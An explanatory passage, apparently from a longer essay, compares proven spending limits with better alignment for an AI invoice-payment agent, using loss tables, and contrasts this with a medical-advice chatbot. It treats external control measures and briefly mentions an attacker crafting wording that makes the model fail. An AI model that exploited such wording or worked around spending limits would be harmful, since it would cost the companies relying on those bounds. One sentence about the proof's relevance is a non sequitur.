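The invoice agent makes up to 20 payments a day of at most £5,000 each. Suppose it gets 0.1% of them wrong, and that in the worst case the company loses the whole payment each time. Then the expected loss is at most:

$$20 \times 0.001 \times £5000 = £100 \text{ a day}$$

The most the company can lose in a day is £100,000, as it proved. Now suppose the payment program had no limits and the account held £2 million, so that a single error could empty it. The table compares the two set-ups, and adds a better-aligned model that makes a tenth as many errors:

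| Error rate | Limits | Expected loss per day, at most | Worst case per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Yes | £100 | £100,000 |
| 0.01% | Yes | £10 | £100,000 |
| 0.1% | No | £40,000 | £2,000,000 |
| 0.01% | No | £4,000 | £2,000,000 |

Better alignment cuts the expected loss by a factor of ten but doesn't change the worst case. The limits bound the worst case, and they also reduce the expected loss by capping the cost of each error. In this example, the limits help more than the better model does. For a company that already has the limits, a better model is the obvious next improvement, because the proof holds whether a £3,000 payment is correct or mistaken.

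The £100 figure doesn't require errors to be independent, unlike the calculation for 1,000 steps. Suppose all 20 payments go wrong together on one day in 1,000, perhaps because of a fault in how the model reads dates. The average loss is still £100 a day, but the company loses £100,000 in a single day. A company that could easily absorb £100 a day might not survive that, so it needs to know both figures.

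The £100 is also less certain than the proven limit. To support an error rate below 0.1%, the company would need to check about 3,000 payments and find no errors. At 20 payments a day, that takes 150 days, and another 150 after each change of model. The result would still apply only to ordinary invoices. Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests that an attacker might find wording that makes the model fail nearly every time, and that day's expected loss could then approach the full £100,000. The proven limit needs no trial period and would hold during the attack.

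A proof that an AI system is safe in a specific deployment holds only while its assumptions do. If an agent had access to a company credit card that the proof didn't account for, a model that asks before using the card would limit the losses until someone noticed the gap.

There is no comparable limit for the chatbot that gives medical advice. If it talks to a million people a day and gives 0.1% of them dangerous advice, that is 1,000 people a day. Better training that cut the rate to 0.01% would spare 900 of them. It would also apply to every other product built on the model, including those whose owners don't know about formal verification.
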